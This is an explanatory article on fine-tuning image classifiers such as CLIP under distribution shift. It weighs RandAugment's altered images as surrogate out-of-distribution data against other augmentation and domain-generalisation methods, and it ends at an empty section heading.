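# Augmented images as a substitute for out-of-distribution data in fine-tuning

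## Fine-tuning and the missing test data

Fine-tuning trains a model further on data for one task, after the model has learned general features from a much larger collection. It is a common way to build an image classifier when labelled images are scarce. An ecologist monitoring wildlife, for example, can fine-tune a pretrained network on photographs from camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) and then run it on photographs from newly installed traps. Photographs taken at the new locations differ in lighting, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation, and the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

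*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, measured the effect. Its camera-trap dataset, iWildCam, covers 182 animal species and 323 traps, and no trap appears in both the training and test sets. The paper scores models by macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight. A network with standard training scored 47.0 on new photographs from the training traps and 31.0 on photographs from unseen traps. Because the benchmark divides the traps at random, the unseen traps should be inherently about as hard as the training traps, so most of the gap comes from the model's unfamiliarity with them.

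New photographs from the training traps are in-distribution (ID) data because they come from the same source as the training set. Photographs from the unseen traps are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which belong to the same task but come from a different source. Each trap is a domain, a group of data collected under shared conditions. Koh and colleagues treat the training distribution as a weighted mixture of domains. The camera-trap problem is one of domain generalisation, where the test domains have zero weight in that mixture.

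Studies of robust fine-tuning commonly assume covariate shift. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally as a change in P(x), the distribution of images, between training and test, while P(y|x), the probability of each label y given the image x, stays the same. The assumption holds for a sharp photograph of a zebra, which shows a zebra wherever the camera stands. It fails for ambiguous images, because species frequencies also vary between camera traps. A blurred spotted cat may most likely be a leopard at one site and something else at another, so P(y|x) changes. Hospitals likewise differ in their patients as well as their equipment. This limits what altered images can do, because a program that changes training images and keeps their labels changes P(x) but not the class proportions.

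### CLIP and the test sets

Much of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from CLIP, a model from OpenAI. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes its training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder g and a text encoder h, which turn their inputs into vectors. Training raises the inner product of g(x) and h(s) for an image x and its caption s, relative to mismatched pairs. To classify images without fine-tuning, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose caption vector has the largest inner product with the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification, and a model used this way is a zero-shot model. The caption vectors serve as the weights of a linear classifier, so fine-tuning can start from them and adjust both the classifier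 and the image encoder on labelled images.

The same paper found zero-shot CLIP much more robust than equally accurate models trained on the labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers test such claims on a fairly small number of datasets. Nearly all of them contain natural shifts, which arise in collecting real images, rather than synthetic shifts, which a program makes by altering existing images.

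| Test set | Training data | What differs in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | A fresh collection that reproduces the original test set, with slight differences |
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Renditions such as paintings and sculptures, for 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Unaltered photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified, for 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet | Hand-drawn sketches of the 1,000 classes |
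| ObjectNet | ImageNet | Objects in varied scenes and from varied viewpoints; 113 classes overlap with ImageNet |
| PACS | One or more of four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | The styles left out of training |
| iWildCam | Photographs from some camera traps | Other traps, with different surroundings and species frequencies |
| FMoW | Satellite images from before 2013, in 62 classes of building or land use | Images from 2016 onwards; the score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions |
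| Camelyon17 | Patches of lymph-node tissue from some hospitals, with or without tumour | Another hospital, mainly with different staining |

The last three belong to WILDS. On Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues got 93.2% accuracy on ID data and 70.3% at the unseen hospital with standard training. Accuracy at the unseen hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, so small differences between methods on this dataset mean little. Koh and colleagues consider PACS and similar datasets useful for controlled study, but not a good guide to the shifts that models face in real use.

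### What fine-tuning gains and loses

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on the five related test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

Results vary a good deal around the average. In *Feature Protection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a smaller CLIP model gained nine points from fine-tuning on ImageNet-V2, the test set most like ImageNet itself. It lost about 12 points on ImageNet-R, 13 on ImageNet-A, and between two and four on ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Fine-tuning helps on data that resemble the training set and does most harm where the zero-shot model was relying on something that cannot be learned from ImageNet photographs.

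The pretrained model does not always have much out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to lose. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the same size of CLIP on iWildCam, accuracy at unseen camera traps rose from 15.2% to 64.1%, because the zero-shot model could barely do the task. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP gets 51.6% on OOD images from Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides with two equally common classes, so it does little better than guessing. The case for protecting the pretrained model's behaviour is therefore much stronger on ImageNet than on tissue slides.

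*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), gives an influential explanation of the loss. They compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only the final classifier, or head. Averaged over ten shifts, fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy (85% against 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% against 66%). They then analysed a two-layer linear model, f(x) = vᵀBx, in which B extracts features and v is the head. The gradient of the training loss with respect to B is a product that contains the training inputs, so it is zero in any direction orthogonal to all of them. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the features in those directions unchanged, while the features along the training inputs change and the head changes with them.

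A small example shows the damage. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, every training input has x₂ = 0, and the pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂. The head is a single multiplier that starts at 1. Linear probing changes only the multiplier, raising it to 2, and recovers the rule exactly. Fine-tuning in very small steps raises both the multiplier and the feature's weight on x₁ until each reaches √2, where the model fits the training data perfectly because √2 × √2 = 2. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1, so the model now predicts 2x₁ + 1.41x₂. This error can't be detected on the training data because x₂ is always 0 there.

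Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Their remedy, LP-FT, trains the head first and then fine-tunes the whole model, so that the encoder changes less. It beat full fine-tuning by one point on ID data and ten points on OOD data. The theory concerns linear models, but Tan and colleagues found signs of the same problem in CLIP. They saved copies of the model during fine-tuning on photographs and trained a new classifier on sketches for each copy. Accuracy on sketches still fell as fine-tuning went on, so the features had deteriorated and the original classifier was not the only problem.

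Wortsman and colleagues took a different route and repaired the model after fine-tuning. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the zero-shot model, θ₀, with those of the fine-tuned model, θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, the large CLIP model reached 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the five shifted sets, better on both than either of the two models whose weights were averaged. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a model that does no better than chance. It apparently works here because the two models share a starting point and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights.

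These methods have not solved the problem. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on one of eight datasets related to ImageNet, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this until they had trained on each dataset. Zero-shot CLIP's average on the OOD sets fell from 48.8% before fine-tuning to 16.3% after it. A CLIP model pretrained on a larger set of two billion examples fell from 53.5% to 16.1%. The study also compared several methods on a CLIP model already fine-tuned on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning lowered its OOD score by 38.0 points, WiSE-FT by 18.1 and linear probing by 2.0. Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the small size of the fine-tuning sets.

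Fine-tuning on a small set does not always cause a collapse, however. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned CLIP's whole image encoder on 16 ImageNet photographs per class. ID accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.8%, and average accuracy on four OOD sets from 57.2% to 61.3%. They stress careful settings, in particular a higher learning rate for the classifier. Hwang and colleagues report that changing the learning rate and the length of training did not prevent the collapse in their models, so the two results are in some tension. At the least, the size of the loss depends heavily on how the fine-tuning is done, so beating a badly tuned baseline is weak evidence that a remedy works.

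Adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model on images with tiny changes calculated to mislead it, can do similar damage. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) gradually replaced the layers of ordinary CLIP with layers adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. As the middle and deep layers were replaced, the model became worse at recognising flowers, food and cars, and less resistant to adversarial changes to those images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that "robust CLIP" did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests on natural variation.

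### A penalty that needs missing images

WiSE-FT acts on weights and so needs no OOD images. But what matters to a user is the model's output, and Yuan and colleagues argue that distance between weights is only a rough guide to how far outputs have moved. A more direct safeguard is a regulariser, a term added to the training loss, that penalises changes in the output on OOD images. If f is the model during fine-tuning and f₀ the pretrained model, the penalty is the average of

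|f(x) − f₀(x)|²

over OOD images x. It needs no labels, since the pretrained model supplies the target. It does need the images, and in the usual setting there are none: the new camera traps have yet to take a photograph.

One option is to compute the penalty on the training images, which Tan and colleagues did under the name of knowledge distillation. Their average accuracy on the five ImageNet shifts was 62.2%, against 53.8% for plain fine-tuning and 58.3% for the zero-shot model. Anyone who proposes better inputs for the penalty has to beat 62.2%, not only the result of plain fine-tuning.

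Real images from other locations are sometimes available, since hospitals accumulate slides and satellites photograph everywhere. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled photographs from 3,215 more camera traps to iWildCam. None of the methods they tried with these photographs was more accurate at the test traps than standard training, so images from outside the training set are evidently not enough on their own. Sagawa and colleagues also point out that no model can be robust to arbitrary shifts, so any choice of extra images is a guess about which shifts will occur.

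The lack of OOD data also makes it hard to choose settings. Wortsman and colleagues compared two learning rates whose results differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to eight points under distribution shift. Someone with only ID data would have had almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

Yuan and colleagues use altered training images, called surrogate OOD samples, in place of the missing OOD data. They create these with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image operations, and compute the penalty on the results, a technique known as functional alignment. Researchers disagree about how useful these surrogates are. Some think random alteration is enough, because a model that stays stable under many arbitrary changes will also stay stable under the real one. Others think robustness to programmed changes does not carry over to the differences between real image datasets.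 A third group thinks alteration can work if it is designed for the expected shift, so that it varies the misleading features and keeps the useful ones.

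## How RandAugment changes an image

RandAugment comes from research on ordinary test accuracy. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019), in *RandAugment*, wanted a cheap way to vary training images so that a classifier would do better on new images from the same source. Two numbers control the procedure: N, the number of operations that each image goes through, and M, the strength of those operations. The user fixes both before training. Each time an image comes up in training, the program does the following:

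1. It draws N operations from a list of 14. Every draw gives each operation a probability of 1/14, so the same operation can come up twice.
2. It applies the operations in the order drawn, all at strength M.
3. It keeps the image's original label.

The program draws operations again each time the same image comes up. The table describes the 14 operations. Its last column gives values for torchvision, PyTorch's image library, at the default strength of M = 9 and an image size of 224 by 224 pixels. The values follow from the formulas in Debian's copy of the torchvision source code, where M runs from 0 to 30.

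| Operation | Effect | Change at M = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| identity | Leaves the image as it is | None |
| autoContrast | Stretches the tones until the darkest is black and the lightest white | Ignores M |
| equalize | Spreads the pixel values more evenly between dark and light | Ignores M |
| brightness | Darkens or lightens | Factor 0.73 or 1.27 |
| contrast | Moves all pixels towards or away from a uniform grey | Factor 0.73 or 1.27 |
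| color | Makes colours duller or more vivid | Factor 0.73 or 1.27 |
| sharpness | Blurs or sharpens | Factor 0.73 or 1.27 |
| posterize | Reduces the number of tones in each colour channel | 7 bits (128 tones) instead of 8 (256) |
| solarize | Inverts pixel values above a threshold | Threshold 178.5 out of 255 |
| rotate | Turns the image | 9° either way |
| shear-x, shear-y | Slants the image sideways or vertically | 0.09 pixels per pixel of height or width |
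| translate-x, translate-y | Shifts the image sideways or vertically | 30 pixels either way |

The brightness, contrast, color and sharpness operations each replace a pixel value v with r + k(v − r), where k is the factor in the table and r is the value of the same pixel in a reference image. A factor of 1 therefore leaves the image unchanged. The reference image is black for brightness, uniform grey for contrast, a greyscale copy of the original for color and a blurred copy for sharpness.

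### One image, two operations

With N = 2, RandAugment picks from 14 × 14 = 196 ordered sequences of operations, all equally likely. Nine of the operations work in two directions, and torchvision picks the direction at random, so one operation has at most 23 different results and a sequence of two has at most 529. Training usually adds random crops and flips, which increase the variety.

Suppose a photograph shows a zebra whose pale stripes have a pixel value of 150 and whose dark stripes have a value of 40. The program randomly picks a brightness increase, then solarize. The brightness increase multiplies both values by 1.27, giving about 190 and 51. Solarize inverts every value above 178.5, so the pale stripes fall to 255 − 190 = 65 while the dark ones stay at 51. The difference between the stripes has shrunk from 110 to 14, so the zebra is now almost plain grey.

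If solarize is applied first, it changes neither value because both are below its threshold. Brightness then raises them to 190 and 51, which makes the stripes stand out more than before. The first result has only a one in 392 chance of occurring, but it shows that two mild operations can together remove a feature that identifies the animal.

### The search that RandAugment replaced

RandAugment simplified AutoAugment, an earlier method by an overlapping team. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a program to search for the best way to alter the images in a given dataset. An AutoAugment policy consists of five sub-policies, and training applies one of them, chosen at random, to each image. A sub-policy is a sequence of two operations, each with its own strength and probability of being used. With 16 operations, 10 strengths and 11 probabilities, there are 1,760 options for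 each of the ten places in a policy, or about 2.9 × 10³² policies in all.

A neural network called the controller proposed policies. For each proposal, the program trained a small image classifier and measured its accuracy on held-out images. Reinforcement learning used that accuracy as the reward to adjust the controller towards better proposals. The controller tried about 15,000 policies per dataset. To reduce computation, the search for ImageNet used only 6,000 images from 120 of the 1,000 classes, but it still took about 15,000 hours of GPU time.

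To tune RandAugment, the user trains the actual model with a few values of N and M and keeps the best, without a controller or a separate search. Cubuk and colleagues estimated that there are about 10² possible settings, and they tried far fewer. For EfficientNet-B7, the largest network they trained on ImageNet, they fixed N at 2 and compared four values of M. Accuracy was 84.0% with standard crops and flips, 84.4% with AutoAugment and 85.0% with RandAugment. On the much smaller ResNet-50, AutoAugment and RandAugment both reached 77.6%, compared with 76.3% for the baseline.

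Random choice can match AutoAugment's long search. The AutoAugment paper tested random policies on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Policies with random operations, strengths and probabilities had an average error of 3.1%, compared with 2.6% for the policy that the search found. RandAugment later reached 2.7% with the same network design. It also chooses operations at random, but the user tunes their overall strength, which probably accounts for most of the improvement over the random policies. Cubuk and colleagues found little to gain from setting each operation's strength separately. When they changed only the strength of rotation or of sideways shifts, accuracy improved by less than 0.2 points.

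The choice of operations still has some effect. On CIFAR-10, adding rotation to a random subset of the operations raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while adding posterize lowered it by 0.3. This training didn't include crops or flips, which probably made the geometric operations more helpful than they would otherwise be. The AutoAugment search, which did include crops and flips, mostly selected colour operations on CIFAR-10 and rarely selected shearing. On photographs of house numbers, it often selected shearing and colour inversion, because many of the digits are slanted and their exact colour doesn't matter.

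### How strong to make the changes

The RandAugment paper criticizes AutoAugment mainly for running its search on a proxy task, with a small model and a small dataset. Cubuk and colleagues trained networks of seven widths on CIFAR-10 and found that the best M rose with width. They then trained one network on eight different amounts of data and found that the best M also rose with the amount of data. A strength chosen on a small proxy is therefore likely to be too low for the full task.

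The second trend surprised them, because researchers usually expect small datasets to need more regularisation. They tentatively suggest that heavily altering a small dataset leaves too little useful signal relative to the noise. Small datasets did gain more from augmentation than large ones, by up to 3.0 points compared with 1.5, but at lower strengths.

These trends are hard to apply to fine-tuning. When a large pretrained model is fine-tuned on a few thousand photographs, the size of the network favours a high M, but the size of the dataset favours a low one. The networks in these experiments also started from random weights, so they had no pretrained features to lose.

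Cubuk and colleagues tuned RandAugment for ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they chose the strength M using 5,000 images held out from the training set, and they left open how RandAugment affects robustness. A strength that gives high ID accuracy may not produce good surrogate OOD samples.

The AutoAugment paper includes one early test on a natural shift. It used a new CIFAR-10 test set that other researchers had collected, much as ImageNet-V2 reproduces the ImageNet test set. A network trained with AutoAugment had an error of 4.4% on the new images, compared with 7.7% for the same type of network trained without it. Error also rose less from the old test set to the new one, by 2.9 points instead of 4.6. This is encouraging, but the new images closely resemble the old ones, and the AutoAugment network was already more accurate on the old set.

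### TrivialAugment and current software

*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the remaining settings. The method draws one operation and a strength from 0 to 30 at random for each image, so there is nothing to tune. ResNet-50 reached 78.1% on ImageNet this way, against the published 77.6% for RandAugment. Müller and Hutter also compared the two methods directly on CIFAR-10, where they tried RandAugment with all 90 combinations of three values of N and 30 of M. The best RandAugment setting gave 96.4%, and TrivialAugment gave 96.6% after one training run instead of 91.

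The ImageNet result used a "Wide" version with larger ranges. Rotation goes up to 135° instead of 30°, and slant goes up to 0.99 instead of 0.3. Müller and Hutter also judged these ranges by ID accuracy, so their results don't show how wider ranges affect accuracy on unseen domains.

Most libraries apply two operations by default, but their default strengths differ. PyTorch's *RandAugment* documentation gives defaults of N = 2 and M = 9, with 31 strength levels, and MindSpore has the same defaults. Keras' *RandAugment layer* uses two operations at strength 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. TensorFlow's library of vision models uses N = 2 and M = 10, and TensorFlow's documentation advises 1 to 3 for N and 5 to 10 for M.

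The same M can give different strengths in different implementations, because their scales differ. In the RandAugment paper, a value of 10 stands for AutoAugment's maximum, and the best value for ResNet-50 was 9. In torchvision the maximum is at 30, so M = 9 is less than a third of full strength. The version in timm, a popular collection of image models for PyTorch, puts the maximum at 10 (Wightman, 2019, *auto_augment.py*). In its standard set of operations, posterize and solarize become weaker as M rises. It also offers an "increasing" set, in which the effect of the operations always grows with M.

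| Effect of M = 9 | torchvision | timm, standard | timm, "increasing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 9° | 27° | 27° |
| Brightness factor | 0.73 or 1.27 | 1.72 | 0.19 or 1.81 |
| Bits kept by posterize | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Solarize threshold | 178.5 | 230 | 26 |

With one bit per channel, a photograph has at most eight colours. By default, timm applies each drawn operation with a probability of only 50%, which partly offsets the greater strength. If a study reports "RandAugment with M = 9" without naming the software, readers therefore cannot tell whether the surrogates were slightly tilted photographs or barely recognisable ones.

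### What the operations can and cannot vary

The 14 operations vary colour, tone, sharpness, position and simple geometry. They imitate some of the differences between two cameras pointed at the same scene, such as exposure, colour settings, focus and a slight tilt.

They can also change an image so much that its label no longer fits. In *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification*, Yang, Sinnott and colleagues (2022) note that a large shift can push the object out of the frame, a large rotation can turn a 6 into a 9, and a colour change can hide the colour that distinguishes one class from another. So whether an operation is safe depends on its strength and the task.

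RandAugment cannot produce other differences at any strength, because it has only the pixels of one photograph and no information about what they depict. This rules out a real change of viewpoint. Rotation, shearing and shifting all move a point (x, y) to (ax + by + c, dx + ey + f), with the same six numbers for the whole image, so the photograph moves like a flat sheet. When a real camera moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and hidden surfaces come into view, but no choice of the six numbers can show the other side of the zebra.

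RandAugment also keeps the background. It applies each operation to the whole image, so every altered copy of a zebra on grass still shows a zebra on grass, unless the zebra has left the frame. If the classifier has learned to rely on the grass, the altered copies will rarely provide counterexamples. For the same reason, the operations do not change which objects occur together.

RandAugment also can't reproduce the style of a drawing. Posterize flattens tones and sharpness emphasises edges, which can make a photograph look a little like a print. But someone sketching a guitar leaves out most of its surface and may exaggerate its shape, and none of the 14 operations does either. RandAugment doesn't change class frequencies.

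These limits matter more for some test sets than others. The operations can reproduce part of the change in lighting and colour between camera traps, but not the new vegetation or the different mix of species. They miss most of the shift in ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and PACS. They come closest to reproducing the staining differences in Camelyon17. However, the color operation only makes existing colours duller or more vivid, and none of the operations is designed to turn one shade of stain into another.

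## The case for training on invented domains

RandAugment's images could be useful even though it can't turn a photograph into a sketch or move the camera. Researchers who train on invented domains argue that a model trained on enough variation will treat an unseen domain as one more variation, even if the altered images don't match the test data.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) puts the argument formally. Suppose a program makes an image o(x, e) from two independent factors. The relevant factor x might be the position of an object, and the irrelevant factor e its texture. Training minimises the average loss over both:

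L = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [l(o(x, e), y)]

Here E is an average, y is the label and l is the loss on one image. If y does not depend on e, texture carries no information about the label, and a model that uses it will make worse predictions. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore texture. In ordinary photographs the two factors often go together, as zebras and grass do, but if every zebra had a random background, a classifier could no longer rely on the grass.

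The argument holds only if the changes to the images leave the correct label intact and cover whatever will differ in the test data. *Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization* (2021) calls these conditions safety and effectiveness. They are hard to satisfy together, because stronger changes cover more possible differences but are more likely to make the object unrecognizable.

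### Random scenes in a simulator

The idea became popular in robotics under the name domain randomisation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to locate an object on a table using only simulated images, then tested them on webcam photographs. For each training image, the program randomly chose the lighting, the camera position, the objects on the table and the texture of every surface. The textures were plain colours, gradients and checker patterns, so the scenes did not look like a real laboratory.

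The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated training images. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials. Many of the best networks started from random weights, so pretraining on real photographs does not explain the result. This is good evidence that training images do not have to look realistic.

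Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. When they left other objects out of the training scenes, the error rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm on cluttered real tables, but only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm for an object alone on the table. Keeping the camera fixed during training raised the error for a lone object to 2.0 cm. Removing random pixel noise made almost no difference. In a separate test with 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the scenes used fewer than 1,000 textures. The training scenes needed a lot of variation, but it also had to be the right kind, since random textures did not make up for missing clutter.

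The randomisation also used some knowledge of the real scene. The researchers placed the simulated camera by hand to match the real one, and the program then varied its position within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes this kind of calibration as the usual first step, which helps the random variations cover real conditions.

Photographs give a researcher much less control than a simulator, which stores the zebra's shape separately from its surroundings and can show the animal from behind or against a different tree. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes data augmentation as a similar but narrower technique, because it can only change the finished image. Researchers who start from photographs have to invent domains by other means.

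### Searching for difficult or unfamiliar domains

One approach looks for images that the current model gets wrong. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, start from one source distribution P₀ and solve a worst-case problem:

min_θ sup_{P: D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ} E_P[ℓ(θ; (X, Y))]

The inner part finds the highest average loss ℓ that the model could have on any distribution P within distance ρ of the source. The outer part chooses the model's weights θ to make that worst case as small as possible. An exact solution would bound the average loss in every domain within distance ρ, but not in domains further away.

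D is a Wasserstein distance, the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability between images. Volpi and colleagues set the cost of moving between two images to half the squared distance between their features in the network's last hidden layer, or to infinity if their labels differ. Two images with very different pixels, such as a grey digit and a coloured copy of it, can therefore be close together. Measuring distance in features gave better results on unseen domains than measuring it in pixels.

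Nobody can search through all possible distributions, so the algorithm alters individual images:

1. It trains the model for a while on the current training set.
2. It takes a sample of images and adjusts their pixels in small steps to increase ℓ(θ; (x, y)) − γc(x, x₀). Here x₀ is the starting image, c is the cost of moving from x₀ to x, and a larger γ keeps the two closer.
3. It adds the altered images to the training set with their original labels.
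4. It repeats these steps K times and then trains the model on everything.

Volpi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and tested it on four other digit datasets. Accuracy rose on the three that differ most from MNIST but fell on USPS, a set of handwritten digits that closely resembles it. They suggest that the search for difficult images did not cover domains so close to MNIST. Training for a severe shift can therefore reduce accuracy on a mild one.

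The user must also choose γ, which controls how far the method searches. Volpi and colleagues point out that cross-validation cannot properly set γ, because that would require images from the unknown domain. They trained several models with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the most confident model.

A second approach trains a neural network to invent the domains. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Generate Novel Domains for Domain Generalization*, argue that changes based on a model's gradients are too subtle to resemble a real change of domain. Their generator G takes images X_k from source domain k, together with the number k̃ of a domain that does not exist, and produces new versions of the images. Four terms control its training:

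- **Novelty:** maximise d(G(X_k, k̃), X_k), the distance between the new images and the originals.
- **Diversity:** maximise the distance d between different invented domains.
- **Reconstruction:** minimise ‖G(G(X_k, k̃), k) − X_k‖₁, the error when G converts the new images back to the originals.
- **Class:** minimise the loss of a separate, pretrained classifier on the new images with the original labels.

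The distance d is another measure of how far one batch of images must move to match another, using features from a network that Zhou and colleagues trained to tell domains apart. The first two terms make the images unfamiliar, and the other two preserve their content. The final classifier gives equal weight to original and invented images.

In tests on four digit datasets, with each left out of training in turn, the generator raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 78.1%. Two further experiments indicated that the classifier needed images that were unfamiliar but still recognisable. With a generator that only translated images between the existing training domains, accuracy was 73.8%, so extra images in familiar styles added almost nothing. Without the reconstruction and class terms, the digits disappeared from the generated images and accuracy was 73.9%.

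The gain was smaller on other data. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.8% on PACS, and from 64.7% to 65.6% on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles. Extra variety could also lower accuracy. In one test, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of real source domains while keeping the number of training images constant. Plain training on two of the digit datasets gave 59.1% on a third, but adding another source dataset lowered this to 57.1%. Three sources still beat the average pair, so variety helped overall, but the result depended on which domains were used.

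### Changing style and texture

MixStyle needs no generator, because it changes an image's style inside the classifier. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, build on research into style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. The early layers of an image network turn a picture into channels, each a grid of numbers. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel carry much of the picture's style. For an image with features x and a second image with features x̃, MixStyle computes:

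γ_mix = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃)

β_mix = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃)

MixStyle(x) = γ_mix · (x − μ(x))/σ(x) + β_mix

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for a photograph, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 for a cartoon. If the photograph's weight, λ, is 0.9, the mixed mean is 2.4 and the mixed standard deviation is 1.2. A value of 3 in the photograph is one standard deviation above its mean, so it becomes 2.4 + 1.2 = 3.6. The pattern within the channel stays the same, while its level and spread move towards the cartoon's. The program draws λ at random from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, and applies MixStyle to about half the training batches and never at test time.

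In the MixStyle paper, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three PACS styles and tested it on the fourth. MixStyle raised average accuracy from 79.5% to 82.8% with randomly paired images, and to 83.7% when the images in each pair came from different labelled domains. Accuracy fell to 75.6% when MixStyle was also applied in the last block, because by that stage the feature statistics it mixes carry information about the class.

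The same experiments show that not every random alteration helps. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, scored 78.5%, and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, scored 78.3%. Both were slightly worse than no augmentation of this kind. On the task of matching people between camera networks, randomly erasing rectangles lowered mean average precision from 19.3 to 14.3, while MixStyle raised it to 23.8. The comparison did not include RandAugment.

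Random convolutions alter the image itself. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) replace each colour channel of each pixel with a weighted sum of all the colour values in a small window around that pixel. They pick the window's width, k, at random from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels, and draw new weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²). Each sum has 3k² terms, so this variance keeps the output on about the same scale as the input. The same weights apply across the whole image, so patches with similar textures still resemble each other afterwards. The convolution changes colours and fine textures but preserves shapes larger than the window.

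A plain network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits averaged 53.5% accuracy on four other digit datasets, and adding random convolutions raised this to 72.9%. Random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation gave 57.0%, and Xu and colleagues list 54.6% for Volpi and colleagues' method. Much of the gain from random convolutions came from colour alone. A convolution with a one-pixel window only recolours the image, though far more strongly than RandAugment's color operation does, and using it on 10% of the training images gave 69.2%.

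The results on PACS were more mixed. With AlexNet, an older network, random convolutions raised accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 69.7% and average accuracy over all four styles from 66.6% to 70.5%. Xu and colleagues then added a penalty on differences between the predictions for three altered copies of an image. Accuracy on sketches rose to 72.0%, but accuracy on photographs fell from 86.6% to 81.8%. Texture helps a classifier recognise photographs, so a model that ignores it loses useful information.

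Random convolutions can also be too strong. Choi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, found that large convolution windows create artificial patterns that obscure the object. They instead apply a small random convolution several times with the same weights, which changes the image gradually and preserves more of its content. They also consider RandAugment not specialised enough for the large shifts that a model meets after training on one domain.

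### What RandAugment leaves out

Yuan and colleagues cite the learned generator and MixStyle as precedents for simulating OOD data, but neither paper uses RandAugment. Both papers train the classifier on the altered examples with their original labels, whereas Yuan and colleagues use altered images to compute penalties. These precedents therefore support the general idea of invented domains more than Yuan and colleagues' way of making or using them.

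Random operations have no equivalent of the novelty term, which pushes the generator away from the training data. With two operations per image, RandAugment leaves one image in 196 unchanged because it draws identity twice, and many other draws change very little. It also doesn't check whether the object is still recognisable. Its only safeguard is a moderate strength M, so it occasionally produces an image like the plain grey zebra. This probably does less harm than removing the generator's safeguards did, because the generator was trained to move its images as far from the originals as possible.

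MixStyle takes its styles from real images, so on a set of tissue slides with several shades of stain, it can mix the statistics of those shades. RandAugment applies the same 14 operations to tissue slides and photos of zebras. But RandAugment can produce a brightness or tilt that no training image has, while MixStyle can only blend styles already in the training set.

Using RandAugment instead of a learned generator may make little practical difference in some cases. On PACS, the learned generator mainly changed contrast and colour, which RandAugment also changes. RandAugment needs no second network or domain labels, and it works with a single training domain, whereas Zhou and colleagues normally trained their generator on three.

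*Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is a closer precedent. It applies operations much like RandAugment's and penalises the difference between the model's predictions for an image and its altered copy. This penalty has essentially the same form as Yuan and colleagues' functional consistency penalty. Xiao and colleagues tried five values of N and four of M, and chose N = 2 and M = 9. On their scale, M = 9 is close to full strength, well above the same setting in torchvision. They report that random operations with this penalty matched or beat the best earlier methods. Their full method also searches for the geometric changes that most mislead the model, so its results do not isolate the effect of random alteration.

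### RandAugment against visual corruptions

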